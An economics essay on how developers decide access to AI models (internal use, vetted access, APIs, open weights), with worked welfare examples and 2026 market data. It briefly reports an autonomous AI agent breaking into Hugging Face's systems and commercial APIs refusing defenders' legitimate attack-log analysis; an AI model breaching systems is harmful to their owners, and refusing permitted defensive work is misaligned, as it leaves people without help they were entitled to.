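# Private incentives and social benefit in decisions about access to AI models

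## How can a developer's interest in an access decision differ from society's?

An access decision is a developer's choice of who may use an AI model, in what form and on what terms. A company that has trained a model can keep it for its own staff, give a few vetted partners access, sell access to anyone who pays, or publish the model's weights. The weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how the model behaves, so anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own machines and change it. A model released this way has open weights, while the developer of a closed model keeps the weights and sells or grants access to the model.

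Companies disagree about whether to make their models open, and some have reversed themselves. RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, a survey by a software-industry analyst firm, covers 96 models, 51% of which are open in some way. OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in 2019, published it nine months later, kept its successor closed, and then released the open-weight gpt-oss models in 2025. Meta went from the open-weight Llama models to the closed Muse Spark.

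Developers usually cite safety when they restrict access to a model and shared benefits when they release it, but money also influences the decision. When a criminal uses a model for fraud, the victim loses money, and when a hospital builds a useful tool on a free model, the hospital gains. Little of that loss or gain affects the developer's profits. The most profitable choice can therefore be a poor one for everyone else, either because it shuts out too many people or because it leaves access too open.

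### The range of access options

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review guided by more than 100 experts, uses seven. It distinguishes customers who may only query a model from those who may also fine-tune it (train it further for their own purposes), and weights released alone from weights released with training data and code. Five levels are enough to show what changes for the developer.

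| Option | What the developer can charge for | What it can monitor | What it can withdraw |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Internal use | Nothing directly; the gain comes through its own work | All use, by its own staff | Everything |
| Vetted access | Use by approved customers | Requests from customers it has identified | One customer's access, or the whole programme |
| Subscription | A flat fee, plus extra for heavy use | Use of its own app | An account, a feature or a model |
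| API | Each unit of text processed | Requests and answers, but little of what customers do with them | A customer's access, a model or a type of answer |
| Open weights | Complements, its own hosted version, sometimes a commercial licence | Only the version it hosts | Nothing that people have already downloaded |

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available only inside the organisation that developed it. Customers don't pay for this use, but the developer benefits through faster coding, automated experiments or better-tuned products. Staff often work with "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request, and outsiders learn only what the company chooses to tell them. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that the race to artificial general intelligence comes with an incentive to gradually reduce outside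 access.

Vetted access limits use of a model to customers or partners whom the developer or a government has approved. In April 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a small group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software. In June it launched one underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with safeguards against cyber and biological misuse, and Claude Mythos 5 went to approved partners with some of those safeguards lifted. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the 5.2 versions keep this split and have the same price, so approved partners pay no more per unit than the public. OpenAI has a similar scheme for its models with strong hacking skills, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

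A subscription typically charges a flat fee for use through the developer's own app, and the developer can change what the fee covers. At the June launch, Anthropic included Fable 5 in its subscription plans for two weeks. It said that subscribers would then have to buy usage credits to use the model until the company had more computing capacity.

An API is an interface through which other companies' software sends requests to a model that the provider runs, usually for a fee per token (a word or a piece of one). Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, point out that a provider can monitor an API, limit how fast anyone uses it, and block a user at any time. The view is still partial. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, describe providers' sight of actual downstream uses as narrow. (Their framework comes from Concordia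 AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that itself publishes open weights.)

Hosting also lets a developer withdraw access to part of a model. With Fable 5, Anthropic screens requests using separate AI systems called classifiers. Requests flagged as related to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (training one model on the outputs of another) go to a weaker model. Anthropic also keeps all traffic for 30 days to look for misuse. It can loosen these controls as easily as it tightened them. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that a September update promised 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions. Anthropic can also cut off access entirely, as it did when it suspended both models after the June launch and later restored them.

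Publishing the weights permanently gives up most of this control. A developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot take back weights it has already released, an asymmetry that Tse and colleagues treat as a defining feature of open-weight risk. Sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can delete their copies, which hinders casual misusers, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that motivated actors can still find a stored or rehosted copy. The developer can publish a fix but cannot make anyone install it. Licences don't restore much control either. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, cite allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes although Meta's licence forbade it.

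A developer can still earn income from a model after releasing its weights. It can sell a hosted version of the same model, and it can reserve commercial rights, as Alibaba does with the largest version of its Qwen 3.8-Max. It can also offer hosted access first and release the weights later. The Chinese company Moonshot opened hosted access to its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 and published the weights eleven days later (Commey, 2026, *Who Does Withholding Delay?*).

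A model that is free to download can still be expensive to run. Solaiman and colleagues estimate that running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B locally takes at least eight Nvidia H100 chips at about $25,000 each, or $200,000 before servers and electricity. Moonshot recommends at least 64 such accelerators for Kimi K3. An API provider carries these costs and recovers them through its price, but when the weights are open, the costs fall on the user or on the company the user pays for hosting.

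### Rent, complements and what falls on others

Rent is income beyond what was needed to bring a product to market, and a seller earns it because rivals cannot supply the same thing. If a developer would have built and launched a model for $60 million a year in income and it earns $100 million, $40 million of that is rent. A wide margin over running costs doesn't prove that a developer is earning rent, because leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop and the developer needed some prospect of recovering that money.

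Developers can earn economic rent from AI models because one person's use takes almost nothing from anyone else's, but the developer can still exclude people who don't pay. *Beyond Private or Public* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) centres its analysis on these two properties. By excluding people, the developer creates the scarcity. RedMonk similarly attributes the turn to closed models at least partly to vendors' wish to create a scarcity they could sell.

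A complement is a product that people want more of when another becomes cheaper. Cheaper models raise demand for cloud hosting and for the chips that models run on. Nvidia can therefore gain from giving away its Nemotron models if doing so leads people to buy more Nvidia hardware.

Uncaptured benefit is value that users and others gain from a model without paying the developer for it. Closed models produce it too. For example, a programmer who would pay $500 a month for a tool priced at $200 gains $300 in uncaptured benefit. With open weights, it can be most of the value. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, and the company's response team wanted to analyse more than 17,000 recorded attacker events. As Commey recounts, commercial APIs rejected the material because it contained real attack commands, so the team finished the work on its own infrastructure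 with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI. A developer earns no per-use fee when someone runs a downloaded copy, so Hugging Face and its users kept whatever value the analysis had.

Externalised misuse cost is harm from misuse that falls on victims or the public rather than the developer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that developers "only internalise some of the potential cost" of the risks their models pose. Only marginal risk should count, meaning the extra harm a release causes compared with what people could already do without it. If an equally capable model is already available for download, a second one adds little harm and, for the same reason, less benefit. The report cautions that small increases in risk, each acceptable on its own, can add up over many releases.

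### Private payoff and social value

P is the developer's private payoff from an access option, and W is the option's value to society as a whole, including the developer.

P = revenue + gains on complements − serving cost − harm the developer pays for

W = P + uncaptured benefit − harm others bear

Neither line includes training costs, because the developer has already spent that money and no access decision can recover it. Users' payments cancel out in W because they add to P and take the same amount from uncaptured benefit, which counts only the value that users keep beyond the price.

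Rivals' lost profit also has to be subtracted from uncaptured benefit. Suppose a free model lets a customer cancel a competing service that cost 10 million a year, of which 6 million was the competitor's profit. The customer saves 10 million, but society saves only the 4 million of computing and labour that the competitor no longer uses. The other 6 million is a transfer from the competitor to the customer. The customer's bill for running the free model has to be subtracted too.

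Commey builds a formal model along similar lines. A private laboratory maximises U = π − χJ, where π is its profit, J is the total harm discounted over time, and χ is the share of that harm the laboratory internalises. The laboratory bears χJ of the harm and others bear (1 − χ)J. A social planner weighs all of the harm against the benefits to everyone.

Subtracting the first line from the second gives the gap:

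W − P = uncaptured benefit − harm others bear

It is positive when outsiders gain more than they lose and negative when they lose more. The following example uses invented figures, in millions a year, to show how either case can lead a developer to the wrong choice.

| Option | P | Uncaptured benefit | Harm others bear | W |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vetted access | 40 | 20 | 5 | 55 |
| API | 100 | 80 | 30 | 150 |
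| Open weights, case A | 70 | 200 | 60 | 210 |
| Open weights, case B | 120 | 200 | 250 | 70 |

In case A, the API is worth 100 million a year to the developer, compared with 70 million for open weights and 40 million for the remaining option, so the developer picks the API. The API is worth 150 million a year to society, but open weights would be worth 210 million. The developer restricts access too much, not out of ill will but because releasing the weights would cost it 30 million a year.

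In Case B, the developer also sells something that a free model makes more valuable, such as cloud hosting, which raises its payoff from open weights to 120. The harm to outsiders from misuse also rises, to 250. The developer releases the weights because 120 is more than the 100 it would get from the API. Society gets 70, but would have got 150 from the API.

The developer can choose wrongly for society only if the gap between private and social benefit varies across the options. If every option had the same gap, however large, the most profitable option would also be the best for society. In case A, moving from the API to open weights reduces the developer's profit by 30 and increases everyone else's net gain by 90, from 50 to 140. In case B, the same move increases the developer's profit by 20 and leaves everyone else worse off by 100. An argument that open weights bring large benefits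 or serious harm to others is therefore incomplete without the same estimate for the API.

The verdicts are also sensitive to the estimate of unpaid harm. With everything else in case A held fixed, open weights are better than the API only if the unpaid harm is below 120, twice the assumed figure. In case B the threshold is 170, so an estimate of 160 instead of 250 would make the release the right decision rather than an excessive one.

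The annual figures also don't reflect that only some of these choices are reversible. Suppose the payoffs are those of case A, except that the unpaid harm from open weights is equally likely to be 60 or 250, and nobody knows which. Immediate release is then worth either 210 or 20 a year, an average of 115, which is less than the API's 150. If a year of API use would reveal which figure is right, the developer could then release the weights if the harm would be 60 and stay with the API if it would be 250, for an average of 180 a year from then on. The table does not include this value of waiting, which depends on whether API use reveals what open release would do. That is doubtful, because people who download weights can remove safeguards that stay in place on an API.

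### What nobody measures well

No reliable real-world estimates exist for the outside benefits and harms in the example. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of what open-weight models contribute to the economy, so they relied on analogies, such as an estimate that open-source software adds about 2.2% to national output in the long run. Evidence of harm is thinnest for public release of the weights, where it is needed most. Tse and colleagues explain that after such a release, the developer cannot observe how people use the model or trace a particular misuse to its source.

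Commey lists six unmeasured quantities that a proper comparison would need. They include how long sophisticated attackers would take to obtain an adequate substitute if the developer withheld its model, how much harm would come from attackers whom only a free release would enable, and how often providers' controls block legitimate defensive work. Without these measurements, Commey could only test assumptions. Controlled access came out best for society in 18.3% of the 2,048 combinations tested. That share fell to 7.7% when Commey narrowed the ranges of the assumptions and rose to 32.3% when they were widened. The percentages show how much the result depends on the ranges the analyst chooses, and should not be read as probabilities.

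Zhang and Zhang derive a systematic market failure in which firms are less open than would be best for society. But in their model, openness directly increases good spillovers, while bad ones grow with usage and market share and have no direct link to openness. This leaves out the main reason to think a release could be excessive, so the model was unlikely to show that firms are too open. Commey argues that private and social rankings can diverge in either direction, which is the safer starting point.

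### What a total leaves out

"Too much" and "too little" here are relative to the option with the largest total welfare, W. This is a crude standard because a total doesn't show who gains and who loses. In case A, open weights bring other people gains of 200 and losses of 60, but the people who gain may not be the people who lose. The gains might go to software companies and the losses to pensioners whom fraudsters target with the model's help. The gains could also reach groups that a paid service neglects. Tse and colleagues mention speakers of low-resource languages, for whom a proprietary developer may see no reason to adapt its product. Someone who cares about distribution could reasonably prefer an option with a lower W.

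The other omission is concentration of power. Solaiman saw a tension between concentrating power and mitigating risks across the whole gradient of release, but only the risks have an obvious place in the accounts. A provider that controls access to a widely used model can watch its users, refuse some of them, or withdraw the service suddenly, and a government can pressure it to do any of these. Commey acknowledges such risks but says that Commey's model includes them only within broader composite terms. Internal use is the hardest case. A company that keeps its best model to itself causes no misuse by outside customers and might have a small W that looks harmless, while the model speeds up the company's research and widens its lead over everyone else. Kwon and Casper observe that such choices determine which systems the public will get later, and when, and that no outsider can scrutinise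 them.

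## When does income from controlled access lead a developer to restrict too much?

A developer that keeps a model's weights private controls the model's price, though cloud partners may resell access on the developer's terms. Once the weights are public, any hosting company can run the same model, and competition pushes the price towards the cost of running it. That is why the developer in case A chose the API even though open weights would have been worth 60 million a year more to society.

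### What a price above cost does

Suppose a developer sells a model for one year, and each customer buys either one unit of use or none. At a price of p, Q = 100 − p customers buy, so a price of 30 brings in 70 customers. Serving each customer costs the developer 10.

At price p, the developer's profit before training costs is (p − 10)(100 − p). If it raises the price by 1, it gains 1 from each customer who stays and loses its margin on the one who leaves. These effects balance at a price of 55, where profit is highest. The developer then serves 45 customers and makes 45 on each, for a profit of 2,025.

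At a price of 10, which only covers the serving cost, 90 customers would buy. The higher price excludes 45 of them, who value the model at between 10 and 55, so each would gain more from using it than it costs to serve them. They forgo an average gain of 22.5 each, or 1,012.5 in total. Economists call this a deadweight loss because nobody receives it, whereas the developer's 2,025 is a transfer from customers.

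| | Price 55 | Price 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Customers served | 45 | 90 |
| Developer's profit before training costs | 2,025 | 0 |
| Customers' gain beyond the price | 1,012.5 | 4,050 |
| Total | 3,037.5 | 4,050 |

The example assumes one price for everyone, which exaggerates the loss. If the developer could sell a full version at 70 and a slower one at 40, and could stop customers willing to pay 70 from buying the slower one, it would serve 60 customers. Its profit would rise to 2,700 and the deadweight loss would fall to 450. Leading developers already sell several models at different prices. A rival with an equally good model would also keep the price below 55.

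Scarce computing capacity can also justify a high price. If the developer had enough chips for only 45 customers, then at a price of 55 the capacity would go to those who value it most. A lower price would create a queue without serving more customers. Anthropic cited such a shortage when it limited how long subscribers could use Fable 5 without paying extra.

### Income that pays for training

Now suppose that training the model cost 1,500. At a price of 55, the developer covers this and has 525 left. At a price of 10, it loses 1,500, so a developer that expected to have to charge 10 would not train the model. Society would then get nothing, whereas the model sold at 55 is worth 1,537.5 to society after training costs.

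Economists have defended above-cost pricing on these grounds for decades. Joseph Schumpeter argued in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942) that temporary monopoly profits reward and finance innovation. Kenneth Arrow argued in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) that information should be free once it exists, because it costs almost nothing to pass on, but that nobody can recover the cost of producing it if it is free. Paul Romer built this into a theory of growth in *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990), where firms invest in new designs because they can charge more than the cost of making each copy.

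The argument supports a price that covers the cost of training, which may be well below the price that maximises profit. In the example, a price of about 32 would bring in the required 1,500 and serve 68 customers. The deadweight loss would be about 244, compared with 1,012.5 at the profit-maximising price of 55. At that higher price, the developer earns 525 more than its training cost, which is rent in the strict sense and not something society needs to provide.

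Risk makes it harder to distinguish rent from the income a developer needs to cover training costs. If one training run in four produces a model that nobody wants, the expected profit before training costs is about 1,519, and the developer needs nearly all of it to justify spending 1,500 on training. Someone who looked only at the successful models would mistake this income for rent.

Once a model has been trained, forcing its price down to 10 would add 1,012.5 to total value, and the model would still exist. But other developers would expect the same treatment and might not train the next one. Patent law deals with the same conflict by granting exclusive rights for a fixed term.

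Arrow's paper also gives a reason not to protect an incumbent's income. If a developer earns 2,025 from its current model and could earn 2,500 from a better one, it gains only 475 by switching, while a newcomer would gain the full 2,500. A secure incumbent therefore has less reason to improve its product.

Anthropic's accounts show how wide the margin can be. The company took in $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). Serving customers cost $2.4 billion, or about 15 cents per dollar of revenue. Computing and infrastructure for research and development cost another $9.7 billion, or about 60 cents, which left about 25 cents to pay for staff, sales and everything else.

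Revenue then rose to $16.96 billion in the third quarter, twelve times the figure a year earlier, as Ehsan reports in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (2026). Anthropic nonetheless made an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second. It put its "run-rate" revenue at $81 billion a year at the end of October. This figure is 13 times the usage fees from the latest 28 days plus 12 times a month's subscription fees, so one strong month raises it sharply. Multiplying third-quarter revenue by four gives about $68 billion.

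OpenAI has less revenue and much larger losses. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) attributes the company's recovery partly to aggressive price cuts, which suggests that competition limits what closed developers can charge. Landymore's *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (2026) cites Wall Street Journal reporting that annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier. OpenAI's operating loss in the latest quarter was $13.5 billion.

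These accounts are consistent with the case for rents in one respect, since the margin over serving cost is wide and most of it goes to research. But they don't establish that prices are as low as they could be, because each company chooses how much to spend on research. A developer that spends its whole margin on racing a rival reports little profit and still excludes customers who can't afford its price. Investors who valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion when it went public presumably expect its margin to exceed its research spending eventually.

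### When the excluded customers would have caused harm

Excluding a customer is no longer always a loss to society if use of the model harms other people. Suppose each unit of use causes 45 of misuse harm on average, which the developer doesn't pay for. The full cost of serving a customer is then 55, made up of 10 for computing and 45 for harm. The developer's profit-maximising price was already 55, so it happens to exclude exactly those customers whose benefit is smaller than the cost they impose.

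Making this developer pay for the harm would raise its own cost from 10 to 55 and its most profitable price to 77.5. Use would fall to 22.5 units, and society would be about 253 worse off than if the developer were left alone. James Buchanan made this general point in *External Diseconomies, Corrective Taxes, and Market Structure* (1969). A charge equal to the harm is right for a competitive industry, where the price would otherwise be too low, but a monopolist already sells too little and the charge cuts its sales further.

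The result depends on the size of the harm:

| Harm per unit | Best price for society | Developer's price if it pays for no harm | Developer's price if it pays for all harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 55 | 55 |
| 20 | 30 | 55 | 65 |
| 45 | 55 | 55 | 77.5 |
| 70 | 80 | 55 | 90 |

If the harm is 20 per unit, the developer restricts access too much even when it isn't charged for the harm. If the harm is 70, it restricts too little when it isn't charged. Charging it for all the harm then makes it restrict too much, but still cuts society's loss from 312.5 to 50. In this example, charging the developer for all the harm is better than charging it for none only when the harm exceeds 60 per unit. A regulator who knew the demand curve could set a partial charge that led to the right price, but nobody knows the demand curve for AI models.

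A more serious weakness of using a high price as a safeguard is that it excludes people who can't pay, who may not be the people who do harm. Suppose that at a price of 10, nine of the 90 customers are fraudsters who each cause harm of 450, so the average is still 45 per unit. Suppose also that fraud is lucrative enough that the fraudsters are willing to pay more than any other customer. Raising the price to 55 then removes 45 honest customers and no fraudsters. Total harm stays at 4,050 while the benefits shrink, and the total value of the service falls from zero to −1,012.5. If the developer instead kept the price at 10 and identified and removed the nine fraudsters, the other 81 customers would gain about 3,280 and there would be no misuse harm.

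Real misusers respond to price in different ways. A spam operation that needs enormous amounts of text may give up when prices rise, and a bored teenager may not pay at all, but a criminal using a stolen card doesn't care about the price. Some rule-breakers evidently do pay, since Ehsan notes that Anthropic's run-rate revenue can include money from customers the company later finds violating its usage policies. Buchanan's argument therefore applies better to harms that rise with ordinary use than to deliberate misuse by a few people.

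### How much do customers overpay?

*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to compare open and closed models as products. It uses daily prices and usage from May to September 2025 on OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models through one API. The data covered roughly 1% or less of the market, depending on how one estimates the total. Nagle and Yue matched the models to scores on four benchmarks, covering science questions, general knowledge, coding and human preference in conversation.

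Closed models processed about 80% of the tokens and earned about 96% of the revenue. Their usage-weighted average price was about six times that of open models. Competition among hosts helps explain the difference. Sixteen companies offered DeepSeek-V3, an open model, whereas only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft offered GPT-5. Five listings for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 all had the same price, which Nagle and Yue take as a sign that Anthropic set it. As in the worked example, several sellers push the price of the open model towards cost, while a single developer controls the price of the closed one.

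The performance gap was much smaller than the price gap. Open models scored about 90% as high as closed ones on the science benchmark. Nagle and Yue also measured how long open models took to match the best closed model of a given week. The average fell from 27 weeks in the first half of 2024 to 13 weeks in the first half of 2025.

Many customers paid more for models that scored worse. The open model Qwen 235B beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on science and coding and cost $0.18 per million tokens, compared with $2.00 for GPT-4.1. Customers still used GPT-4.1 far more. After adjusting for price and benchmark scores, Nagle and Yue estimated that customers used open models 63% to 88% less than comparable closed ones.

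They then simulated customers switching to open models. For each closed model in each week, they looked for an open model that was both cheaper and better on a benchmark, and moved all the closed model's usage to it. Average prices fell by about 70%. Applying that percentage to an estimated $35.1 billion market for 2025 gave $24.8 billion a year in forgone savings. Estimates under other assumptions ranged from $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion.

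Most of that figure, which is often read as a measure of waste, is a transfer from closed developers to customers. The simulation holds usage fixed and calculates how much less customers would pay. In the worked example, the equivalent figure is the 2,025 that 45 customers would save at a price of 10. The loss to society in that example is the 1,012.5 of value from use that never happens, and Nagle and Yue didn't estimate the equivalent of that loss. Society would also gain if the open models needed less computing or did better work, and would lose whatever customers spent on switching to them.

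Nagle and Yue call a closed model "dominated" when an open alternative is cheaper and better, judging only by price and benchmark scores. They acknowledge that customers may have good reasons to pay more, such as reliability, legal recourse against an established supplier, or good model behavior that benchmarks don't capture. They also list worse reasons, such as ignorance of newer models or a manager's fear of blame for choosing an unfamiliar supplier, and their data can't separate the two kinds. They also acknowledge that customers could get some of the savings by switching to newer and cheaper closed models.

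The sample also leaves out subscriptions, chatbots that developers run themselves, customised models and open models that companies run on their own machines. Nagle and Yue argue that OpenRouter's users are unusually willing to try alternatives, so the wider market probably neglects open models even more. That is plausible for customers who buy through an API, but we can infer little from it about a bank that has been running Llama in its own data centre. The author note to Nagle's *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era* (2025) discloses that Nagle is also advising chief economist at the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects. This is a reason to check the paper's assumptions, most of which it states, but not to dismiss its results.

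The short catch-up times also limit how much harm a closed developer can do by withholding weights. Someone who can't afford the best closed model can use an open one that is a few months behind, and loses only the difference in value between the two. That difference may be close to nothing for drafting routine emails, but a slightly weaker model may fail altogether at a long, difficult programming task, in which case the customer loses the full value of having it done.

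### Open models gained ground in 2026

Published figures for open models' share of use range from 20% to more than half, mostly because they come from different dates and platforms.

Mozilla reported in July 2026 that open models account for roughly a third of real-world AI usage but only 4% of revenue. These figures cover different periods. According to Shrivastava's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* (2026), the 4% is for May to September 2025, when open models handled about a fifth of use, and the one-third share is for late 2025. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) cites the same Mozilla report but pairs the 4% with 20% of tokens, which is the consistent comparison. Mozilla's estimate of $24.8 billion in possible savings is identical to Nagle and Yue's and shouldn't count as separate evidence.

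By August 2026, open-weight models were processing 56% of tokens on the AI Gateway run by Vercel, a web-hosting company, according to *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026).

| Period | Platform | Measure | Open models' share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May–September 2025 | OpenRouter | Revenue | About 4% |
| May–September 2025 | OpenRouter | Tokens | About 20% |
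| Late 2025 | OpenRouter | Tokens | Nearly a third |
| August 2026 | Vercel's AI Gateway | Tokens | 56% |

A fourth figure differs from the others because it is a share of open-model use, not of all use. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, found that Chinese models had 72.7% of the tokens processed by leading open models on OpenRouter in January 2026.

Shares of tokens also differ from shares of tasks and of money. In June 2026 the five models that processed the most tokens on OpenRouter were all open-weight, but Shrivastava reports that Google had 28.7% of requests, and Anthropic and OpenAI together had about 20%. AI agents, which call a model repeatedly to finish a task, account for much of the difference. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) attributes 79% of tokens in November 2026 to software that behaves like an agent, up from 19% a year earlier. 凤凰网科技's *OpenRouter年度报告*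 (2026), a Chinese news report on the same study, adds that this software accounted for 54% of spending and 21% of responses. An average agent request in October carried about 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for software that people used directly.

Customers could therefore change the habits that Nagle and Yue observed. The average price of a million paid tokens on OpenRouter fell from $0.88 in early January 2026 to $0.14 in late November. OpenRouter attributes 28% of the fall to customers moving to cheaper open-weight models and 33% to reuse of stored input, which providers bill at a lower rate. Total spending on the platform still rose more than eightfold because paid use grew 52-fold.

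OpenRouter and Vercel are designed to make switching between models easy, so cheap models would probably gain there first. Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold over roughly the same period, mostly from business customers who pay by use. Cheap open models attracted a lot of new work, but they did not stop the leading closed developer from expanding.

### How developers hold on to customers

Fast imitation threatens a developer that needs rents to pay for training. The developer in the worked example earns 2,025 a year, so it needs about nine months of sales to recover its 1,500. If a free equivalent appeared after 13 weeks and every customer left at once, the developer would have earned only about 506. A developer in this position has to keep customers after losing its technical lead, or find some other reason to train models. A company with other products to sell may release its own weights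 to stop a future rival from earning such margins.

Switching costs are a large part of why customers stay with a developer. A company that has spent months adjusting its instructions, tests and software to the quirks of one model has to repeat some of that work if it moves to another. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a note for investors, argues that a lead on benchmarks loses half its value in six to twelve months but that switching costs last longer. Its main example is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which it says has 54% of the enterprise coding market. It describes Claude Code as embedded in customers' systems for testing and releasing software, so that swapping the model would not displace the tool.

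A developer can turn these costs into a higher price. If an equally good model is available at 10 and moving to it would cost a customer 20, the developer can charge almost 30 without losing the customer. The customer is right to stay, and society saves the cost of a pointless move. But if the developer made moving harder than necessary, for instance by using formats that no other model can read, the extra cost is waste that only protects its income.

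Some of what looks like lock-in is payment for a better service, and customers who pay more for a system that works aren't overpaying. Shrivastava reports Mozilla's finding that 63% of organisations adopting closed models got them into production, compared with 51% for open ones. Large companies did much better than small ones with closed models, at 73% compared with 54%, but size made little difference with open models. Mozilla attributes this to support services, which large companies can buy for closed models but which are less mature for open ones. Projects with help from an established vendor reached production 67% of the time, twice the rate of projects that companies built alone.

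Developers also use subscriptions and contracts to keep customers. Within its usage limits, a flat subscription makes each extra request free to the subscriber, so a rival can't win individual tasks by being cheaper. Fixed fees can also improve access. If all the demand in the worked example came from one large customer, the developer could charge 10 per unit plus an annual fee of just under 4,050. The customer would use all 90 units and no worthwhile use would be lost, although nearly all the gain would go to the developer. With many different customers, a single flat fee still shuts out anyone who would use the model only occasionally.

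Most of Anthropic's income comes from usage fees, and Kahn explains that many customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. Meanwhile, the company has signed purchase commitments and leases worth $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Anthropic has responded by offering business customers lower rates if they sign non-cancellable multi-year contracts with a minimum spend.

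A minimum spend weakens competition even when the discount is generous. Suppose a company pays $10 million a year for a closed model and could move half the work to an open model for $2 million. Without a commitment, it would save $3 million. If it has promised to spend $10 million regardless, moving the work would cost an extra $2 million, so it won't switch until the contract ends. However, the large computing commitments also give a developer a reason to widen access. If it has to pay for chips whether or not anyone uses them, it earns nothing from idle ones and can gain by cutting prices to serve customers it would otherwise have priced out.

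Limits on distillation protect a developer's income by hindering rivals rather than by retaining customers. A competitor that trains on a leading model's answers can imitate some of its abilities without repeating all of the original research. OpenAI and Anthropic both forbid customers from using their models' outputs to build competing models. When OpenAI launched its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, it hid the model's raw reasoning from users and cited competitive advantage as one reason.

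If copying were free and immediate, few developers could recover the cost of training by selling access, so some protection against copying may be justified. But a developer can't always tell a copier from an ordinary heavy user. Anthropic's classifiers send both suspected copiers and suspected misusers to a weaker model, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a restriction is meant for safety or to protect income. A researcher who asks thousands of similar questions to test a model's reliability could be treated as a copier and get answers from the weaker model while paying for the stronger one.

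## Why would a company give a model away, and when is that too much?

A company that publishes a model's weights lets any hosting firm undercut its price, so it needs another way to recover the cost of training. Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, told analysts in 2025, "If I spent billions to build it, I wouldn't give it away." RedMonk, which recounts the remark, calls open weights a tactic rather than a business model. Nvidia, Alibaba, Meta and OpenAI have all used it. Giving a model away often benefits other people too, but a company can profit from doing so even when the model costs more to train than the value it adds to society.

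### Models that sell something else

The software entrepreneur Joel Spolsky observed in a 2002 essay that smart companies try to make the complements of their products cheap. Nvidia is the clearest example in AI. It supplies most of the chips that AI models run on, and RedMonk reckons that its hardware margins can cover the cost of developing its free Nemotron models. Nvidia doesn't need people to choose Nemotron, because other companies' open models also increase demand for its chips. That gave it a commercial reason to oppose restrictions on open models, as its chief executive did in an open letter in July 2026.

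Alibaba gives away its Qwen models. Its cloud business sells access to them and help with deployment, as Jamison and Yu (2026) note in *Competing for the Future of AI*. A customer who starts with a free copy can therefore move to Alibaba's servers without changing models, but could also move to another company's servers, so Alibaba's gain is less certain than Nvidia's. IBM instead sells consulting and software to clients who use its Granite models, which are small enough for them to run on their own machines.

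Meta's main business is advertising, which is less directly connected to a free model. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024) that selling access to models wasn't Meta's business, so releasing Llama didn't undercut its revenue. Meta may also have gained from the release if cheaper tools for making posts and adverts bring more of both to Facebook and Instagram.

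Open models complement cloud hosting, so a cloud company can also profit from models it didn't train. Amazon can host open models that other companies paid to develop, and RedMonk notes that Amazon and Microsoft have developed models less aggressively than Alibaba and Google. If every cloud company waited for another to pay, they would produce too few open models.

### When the gain comes from a rival's income

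Suppose users need both a model and hosting, and each user buys either one unit of each or nothing. If the model costs m and hosting costs h, then 100 − m − h users buy. For simplicity, running costs are zero. One cloud company does all the hosting, and a rival sells the only model at 30.

The host earns h(70 − h), which is highest when it charges 35. If it trains a model as good as the rival's and gives it away, nobody pays the rival any more. The host then earns h(100 − h), which is highest when it charges 50.

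| | Rival sells its model at 30 | Host gives away an equal model | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Price of hosting | 35 | 50 | +15 |
| Total price to users | 65 | 50 | −15 |
| Users served | 35 | 50 | +15 |
| Host's income before training costs | 1,225 | 2,500 | +1,275 |
| Rival's income | 1,050 | 0 | −1,050 |
| Users' gain beyond the price | 612.5 | 1,250 | +637.5 |
| Total | 2,887.5 | 3,750 | +862.5 |

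The host gains 1,275 but society gains only 862.5, because the rival loses more than users gain. So the host will pay up to 1,275 to train the free model. If training costs 1,000, the host ends up 275 better off and society 137.5 worse off, even if nobody misuses the model. Economists call this business stealing. Gregory Mankiw and Michael Whinston showed in *Free Entry and Social Inefficiency* (1986) that it can draw too many firms into a market when each must pay a fixed cost to enter.

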